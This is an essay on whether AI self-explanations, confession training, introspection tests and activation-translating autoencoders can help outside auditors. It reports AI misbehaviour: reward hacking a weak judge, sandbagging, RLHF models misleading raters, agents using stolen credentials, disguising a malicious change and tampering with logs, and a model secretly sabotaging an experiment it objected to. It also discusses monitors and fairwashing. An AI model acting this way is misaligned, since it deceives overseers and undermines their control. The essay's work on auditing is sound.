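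OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give better accounts of its own misconduct. The model first answers the user, then writes a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting that it cheated.

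In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of responses. Because OpenAI's figure is a share of all responses, the share of misbehaviour that went unreported was higher. It would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44 percent if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the model hadn't noticed a mistake.

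OpenAI also tried training with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually confessed to nearly 100 percent of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the scorer, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check this. If the judge accepts true confessions more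 than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average than lying.

The argument is persuasive for crude cheating but weaker when a model can predict what the judge can check. Such a model could report a small fault and leave out a serious one. After a long technical task, the judge might find it as hard to verify that nothing else went wrong as to verify the work itself.

Confession training also made the model's reports worse on a sandbagging test, in which it was told that the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline, but the missing motive is the most important part of the report for an auditor.

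They also tested whether confessions helped a monitor on OpenAI's monitorability tests. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the model's reasoning, partly because many of the tests ask what influenced an answer, not whether the model broke a rule. A big advantage of confessions is that they still work when a model writes no reasoning. But they follow a fixed form, and a model may answer honestly without mentioning something it wasn't asked about.

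### Training models to explain causes

A confession mainly covers what a model did wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to train models to describe what caused their behaviour. In one experiment, they recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and again without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

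The trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model and 58.1 percent for a Llama model with the same training. On a harder task, predicting the effect of changing Qwen's activations, Qwen's copy was right 64.0 percent of the time and Llama 54.1 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own workings, but a closely related model may explain them just as well. In one of their tasks, models described what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge gave the descriptions from a copy of that model 76.2 out of 100 and those from the older Llama 3 8B 77.0, a negligible difference. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best. Similar internals seem to help, so an auditor might be able to use a related model to explain the one being audited.

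These explainers learned from tens of thousands of examples the researchers had checked by experiment, and the hint task was very uniform. An auditor looking for an unknown cause has no such examples. Li and colleagues themselves warn that in high-stakes cases people must always check a model's self-descriptions with more rigorous methods.

### Introspection

Introspection is harder to test, because a model that describes its "thoughts" may only be imitating people in its training data who describe theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a neural network, for example, may be accurate only because its developer trained it to say so. The model must also not have worked out the answer by reading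 its own output, and it must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

To create a state with known content, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a user asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting pattern roughly represents dust. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, includes a prompt for such a test stating that half the trials will contain no injection.

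Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these 2025 experiments, detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested introspection.

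In a second experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations. This is evidence that the model used its earlier internal state to answer, but also that someone who can alter that state can change the model's account of its intentions.

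If a model misses four fifths of the injected concepts, an auditor can conclude very little from its failure to report one. Its positive reports may also be unreliable when the state is rare. Even if the model raises no false alarms in 100 trials, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so false alarms could outnumber correct reports, as they can with lie-detection probes. Lindsey adds that even a correct report may contain invented details, such as a claim that the injected thought felt "overly intense".

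### Translating activations into text

The leading translation tool is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives the activation from one point in a text and writes a short description of it.
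2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to recreate the original activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the recreated activation is close to the original.

Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the recreated activation *ĥ*. The trained tools recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these tools with an "activation oracle", which instead answers a specific question about an activation.

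The training does not reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in principle pass information in a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and found that the second copy could still recreate the activations nearly as well.

They give two reasons to read a model's activations instead of asking it whether it had recognised a test. The model may lie, and the question may prompt it to look back over the conversation and notice clues it had missed. The tool reads only one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to work out something new.

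Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for detecting signs that a model has recognised a test. Nobody can observe this recognition directly, so the researchers checked the tool by changing conditions that should make recognition more or less likely. The tool's measure rose when they strengthened the related activation patterns and fell when they weakened them. When they made test prompts more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests. The tool found signs of recognition on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding test but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. These figures are useful for comparing conditions but are not probabilities. In one blackmail test, the tool found recognition less often than it appeared in the model's own writing, because the researchers had applied the tool to only 50 points in each long response.

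The tool also invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. This may be because the tool starts out as a kind of summariser. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby points. Their tools made false claims at a roughly constant rate during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased on other companies' models, and proposed a different training reward that curbs the increase.

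An auditor can catch the tool's false claims about the text by checking the text itself, but false claims about the model's motives are much harder to catch. The tool is therefore most useful for producing leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English speakers in Russian, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken them for native Russian speakers. Researchers followed this lead and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. An outside auditor would have needed access to the training data to confirm this.

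The tool also helped in the hidden-objective game, though the AI agents that used it still usually failed. They found the model's secret aim 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other tools.

### Newer tests and monitoring

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tool on tasks closer to an audit. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with broken software and sometimes made up a result without saying so. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations at that point included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as fake.

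The tool did less well at showing whether a hint had caused an answer, which is the question behind the planted-hint test. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to work out from the tool's description alone whether the mark was the cause. The judge's accuracy improved early in the tool's training, but neither further training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* also found that interpretability tools gave no advantage in its experiments on Qwen. An auditor still has to change a suspected cause and run the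 model again to find out whether it caused a decision.

Some of the tool's abilities got worse with longer training, even as it got better at recreating activations. A developer could therefore report a better reconstruction score for a tool that had become less useful to auditors. Rewarding accurate claims helped, but the descriptions became vague when the researchers did this throughout training. Adding the reward only briefly at the end worked better.

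In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because written reasoning may become less revealing. Using translation tools this way takes a lot of computation, because the original one writes hundreds of words or word pieces for every activation it reads. Averaging the activations over a longer passage takes less computation but can hide a brief signal. Bazzani and Mossing found that a secret word became harder to detect as they averaged over more text, whereas a made-up result became easier to detect until they averaged over more text than the made-up passage contained.

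An auditor judging a monitor built on such a tool should therefore ask how much of each transcript it reads and how much text it averages over. The auditor could then plant brief and extended misbehaviour in a set of transcripts to see what the monitor misses.

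## When better self-explanation does not help outside oversight

AI systems that explain themselves well could save auditors a lot of work. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse roughly a week of activity by OpenAI's agents. With an accurate summary from each agent, they could have gone straight to the ones that planned the attack. Good explanations also help auditors decide which factor to change first in their tests. A judge or legislator who can't interpret activations can still read an explanation and ask a follow-up question.

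Some evidence suggests that explanations help non-specialists. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI model that was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5 percent. Those who also saw AI-written explanations scored 72.5 percent, while those who saw explanations by human experts scored 55.5 percent. The AI-written explanations also helped people most when the model was wrong, but people still recovered from its mistakes less than half the time.

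### Persuasion can grow faster than accuracy

Suppose that 10 percent of AI systems have a hidden flaw, and that an auditor asks each system about its own behaviour. Sound systems give a reassuring account 95 percent of the time and flawed ones 60 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 855 sound ones and 60 flawed ones will reassure the auditor. The chance that a system with a reassuring account is flawed is therefore:

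(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.915 = 6.6%

Hearing the account lowers the risk from 10 percent to 6.6 percent. Now suppose the developer trains its systems to explain themselves better. The result depends on what the training does to the flawed ones:

| Systems | Sound ones that reassure | Flawed ones that reassure | Risk after a reassuring account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 95% | 60% | 6.6% |
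| After training that makes accounts more persuasive | 99% | 95% | 9.6% |
| After training that makes accounts more honest | 99% | 20% | 2.2% |

A developer that tested both kinds of training only on sound systems would see the same improvement from each. But after the persuasive training, 95 of every 100 flawed systems reassure the auditor and give no reason to look further. An auditor who didn't know about the training would still believe the risk was 6.6 percent.

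In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of training that rewards a model for answers people would rate highly. They trained small language models either to answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, or to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

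The training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. With one version of the reward, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after it. With another version, they accepted 46.7 percent before and 70.2 percent after. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. These figures correspond to the share of flawed systems that reassure the auditor in the example.

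The judges spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. Those programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on a few quick tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off from RLHF, which raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 percent but also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

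Professional auditors have more than ten minutes, and Wen and colleagues used models that were small even in 2024. But auditors face longer and more technical material, and they may have no answer key to reveal their mistakes.

The remedy is to reward accuracy directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for pleasing a rater, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. A developer could train self-explanations the same way, as Li and colleagues did using causes they had established by experiment.

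An auditor can also measure how often flawed models reassure it by questioning models with known flaws. At the rates in the table, about 28 of 30 such models would reassure the auditor after the persuasive training, but only 6 would after the honest training. However, planted flaws may differ from flaws that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, and it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs from ordinary RLHF.

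### How readers respond to explanations

People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people an AI model's reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they trusted the reasoning highly and were not very willing to check it.

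In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw one kind of explanation throughout.

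| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

"Helpful" here meant that the explanation helped the person understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, even though a different model had written it after the answer was given. It also led people to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation did.

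Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them, but in their study, people who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against an answer did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so a gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate, and that fewer people outperformed the AI. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. AI monitors can also be misled. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a model's reasoning sometimes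 led a small monitor to abandon a correct judgement, though it rarely misled a stronger one.

The LSAT experiment probably turned out better because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. Palod's participants often didn't know enough physics or chemistry to check the arguments they read. This interpretation fits earlier research reviewed in *PaperTrail* (2026), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. An auditor should therefore ask the system to link each claim to something checkable, such as a log entry. The auditor can also ask it for the strongest argument against its own reassurance.

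### Choosing the most convenient explanation

A developer that dislikes one explanation can often find another. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have conflicting interests. A bank that has refused someone a loan has little reason to offer an explanation that would help them challenge the decision. A developer is in a similar position when an audit could delay its product.

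Bordt and colleagues examined methods that explain a decision after it is made, for example by finding a change that would have reversed it. A bank might tell an applicant that he would have got the loan if he had earned €10,000 more. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, the researchers found more than 100 possible explanations of this kind for every individual. The bank could choose one about income and never mention one about age, and what it told the applicant would still be true. Different methods also identified different facts as most important. Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can settle which method is right, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision.

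Language models make selection even easier because the developer can ask again. In the example, a flawed system that was honestly trained gives a reassuring account 20 percent of the time. If the developer asks ten times and submits the best answer, the chance of getting at least one reassuring account is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Sound systems would almost always produce one too. The risk after a reassuring account would then be 9.0 percent instead of 2.2 percent, so the honest training would lose most of its benefit.

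A company can also explain an unfair model with a simpler one that looks fairer. *Fairwashing* (2019) formally defined this practice. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a gap of 15 percentage points. It publishes simple rules that supposedly describe its model. The rules match every decision except that they approve 75 women whom the model refused, so they agree with the model 96 percent of the time but show a gap of only 7.5 points.

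In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built explanations that made unfair models look fairer, using models trained on four real datasets. Explanations required to be at most half as unfair as the model matched between 81 and 96 percent of its decisions, depending on the dataset. They worked about as well for people whose cases the researchers hadn't used to build them, so an auditor can't expect to expose the deception by checking a new group. The researchers suggest calculating how fair or unfair an explanation could look while matching the model closely. If that range is wide, an auditor can learn very little about the model's fairness from the explanation.

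As a simpler remedy, Bordt and colleagues propose that an examiner who can query the system ignore the supplied explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice when the auditor knows what to look for, as in a discrimination audit. It goes too far when the problem is unknown, because even a self-serving explanation may contain a useful lead. In that case, the auditor should generate the explanations, or at least receive every one the developer generated.

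### Detail that only a few people may read

A more revealing self-explanation also gives a developer more reason to restrict access to it. Raw reasoning can contain methods that a rival could copy, and a precise explanation of why a model refused a request might help an attacker get around the refusal. Palod and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning. METR has seen the raw reasoning from these companies and Meta, but only under agreements that the companies were free to decline.

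The non-specialists who would gain most from a readable account may therefore never see it, and a summary may be a poor substitute. In Palod's experiment, participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 61.7 percent of the answers correctly when shown the raw reasoning and 51.8 percent when shown a summary. The groups were small, so the difference is only suggestive. Young's results give a stronger reason for concern, because models mentioned a planted hint much less often in their answers to users than in their reasoning.

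Sometimes nobody outside a small group can question the model. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack and restricted it from research. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. These restrictions may have been a sensible precaution against further harm, but they made the model's ability to explain itself irrelevant to the investigation.

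An auditor can make restricted reasoning more useful to the public by comparing a random sample of the developer's summaries with the raw text and publishing how often they left out something important. If a sample of 300 summaries had no serious omissions, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to rely on unchecked summaries from the developer.

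### An account in place of records

Logs are long, so a developer may offer a clear explanation instead, and a busy auditor may accept it. METR saw the danger of this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. One of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this episode for METR didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its analysis "substantially misleading".

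A second AI agent then reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no evidence that either agent had lied or deliberately played down the deception. METR could correct their accounts only because it had the transcript.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that ordinary coding agents also exaggerate, severely overselling their results in 1.8 percent of real coding sessions. That would be 1,800 seriously misleading reports in 100,000 sessions. A manager could probably tolerate that rate for routine work and catch many of the errors later, but an auditor looking for one rare act of sabotage could not, because the report on that act may be among the misleading ones.

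The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, and interview staff. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Self-explanations could shorten it by showing investigators where to start, but they can't replace that access.

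METR reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with logs, so records need protection too. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security. A developer could store logs where its agents can't change them and commit to them in advance. The auditor could then state whether each conclusion in the report rests on a record, a test or only the system's own account.

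### Decisions made by the company

If every agent on OpenAI's message board had given a complete and honest account of its actions, investigators would have known why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They still would not have known why the company failed to stop them after one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in May. That depends on what employees knew, whom they told and what their managers decided.

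Gomez and colleagues leave such questions to governance audits, which also cover the conditions for releasing a model and how staff can raise concerns. They point out that weak oversight and flawed safety processes can make a catastrophe more likely, but that model tests largely don't cover them. In December 2025 they found little evidence that checks on leading developers extended to company-wide governance.

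An AI system may have information about these matters if it helped write a risk report or took part in internal discussions. This will happen more often as AI does more of the developers' work. But a model that drafted a report may lack information about what executives discussed after reading it, and its account would still be a single source.

The remedy is for auditors to follow each finding about a model by asking the company when anyone first noticed the behaviour, who had the authority to act, and what they did. Auditors can compare the answers with dated messages, minutes and interviews. METR moved in this direction in May by assessing each company's internal use of AI as a whole instead of a single model, and by designing the assessment to recur periodically instead of following product launches.

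### When better accounts do help

The most important condition for self-explanation to help oversight is that auditors can check the account against independent evidence. In the example, a reassuring account from a system trained to be persuasive leaves a 9.6 percent risk of a flaw. If the auditor then runs a test that finds 70 percent of flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the risk to 3.1 percent. If details in the account help the auditor design a test that finds 95 percent of flaws, a clean result lowers it to 0.5 percent.

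A system's account of itself can help an auditor decide what to test even if it is almost worthless as evidence. It could also direct the auditor away from the flaw, so the auditor should keep some time for tests that the account did not suggest. A detailed account is more useful for choosing tests than a vague one because it contains more claims that a test could prove false.

The auditor also has to choose the questions. In a test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent on an experiment it objected to. It secretly replaced important values with zeros and let the run appear to succeed, and it admitted this only when asked directly. A developer that controlled the questions could have left that one out, perhaps without meaning to. An auditor should be able to ask follow-up questions without showing them to the developer first,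 and to put the same question to several copies of the system in separate conversations.

Finally, false accounts must have consequences. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation can build trust only if others can test it and the person giving it expects to deal with them again. Someone who explains a decision once and never returns has little to lose by misleading people. Developers deal with auditors repeatedly, but many can end the relationship at any time.

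A penalty for false accounts also has to be large enough to make up for the ones nobody catches. If auditors check one account in ten and detect 80 percent of the false ones they check, a false account has an 8 percent chance of being caught. Deception would then be unprofitable on average only if the fine were more than 12.5 times what the company gained from it. If auditors checked a larger share of accounts, a smaller fine would be enough.

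The penalty should apply to a company that knowingly or carelessly presents a false account as evidence, and never to an honest admission, whether a model makes it during training or a company passes it on to an auditor.
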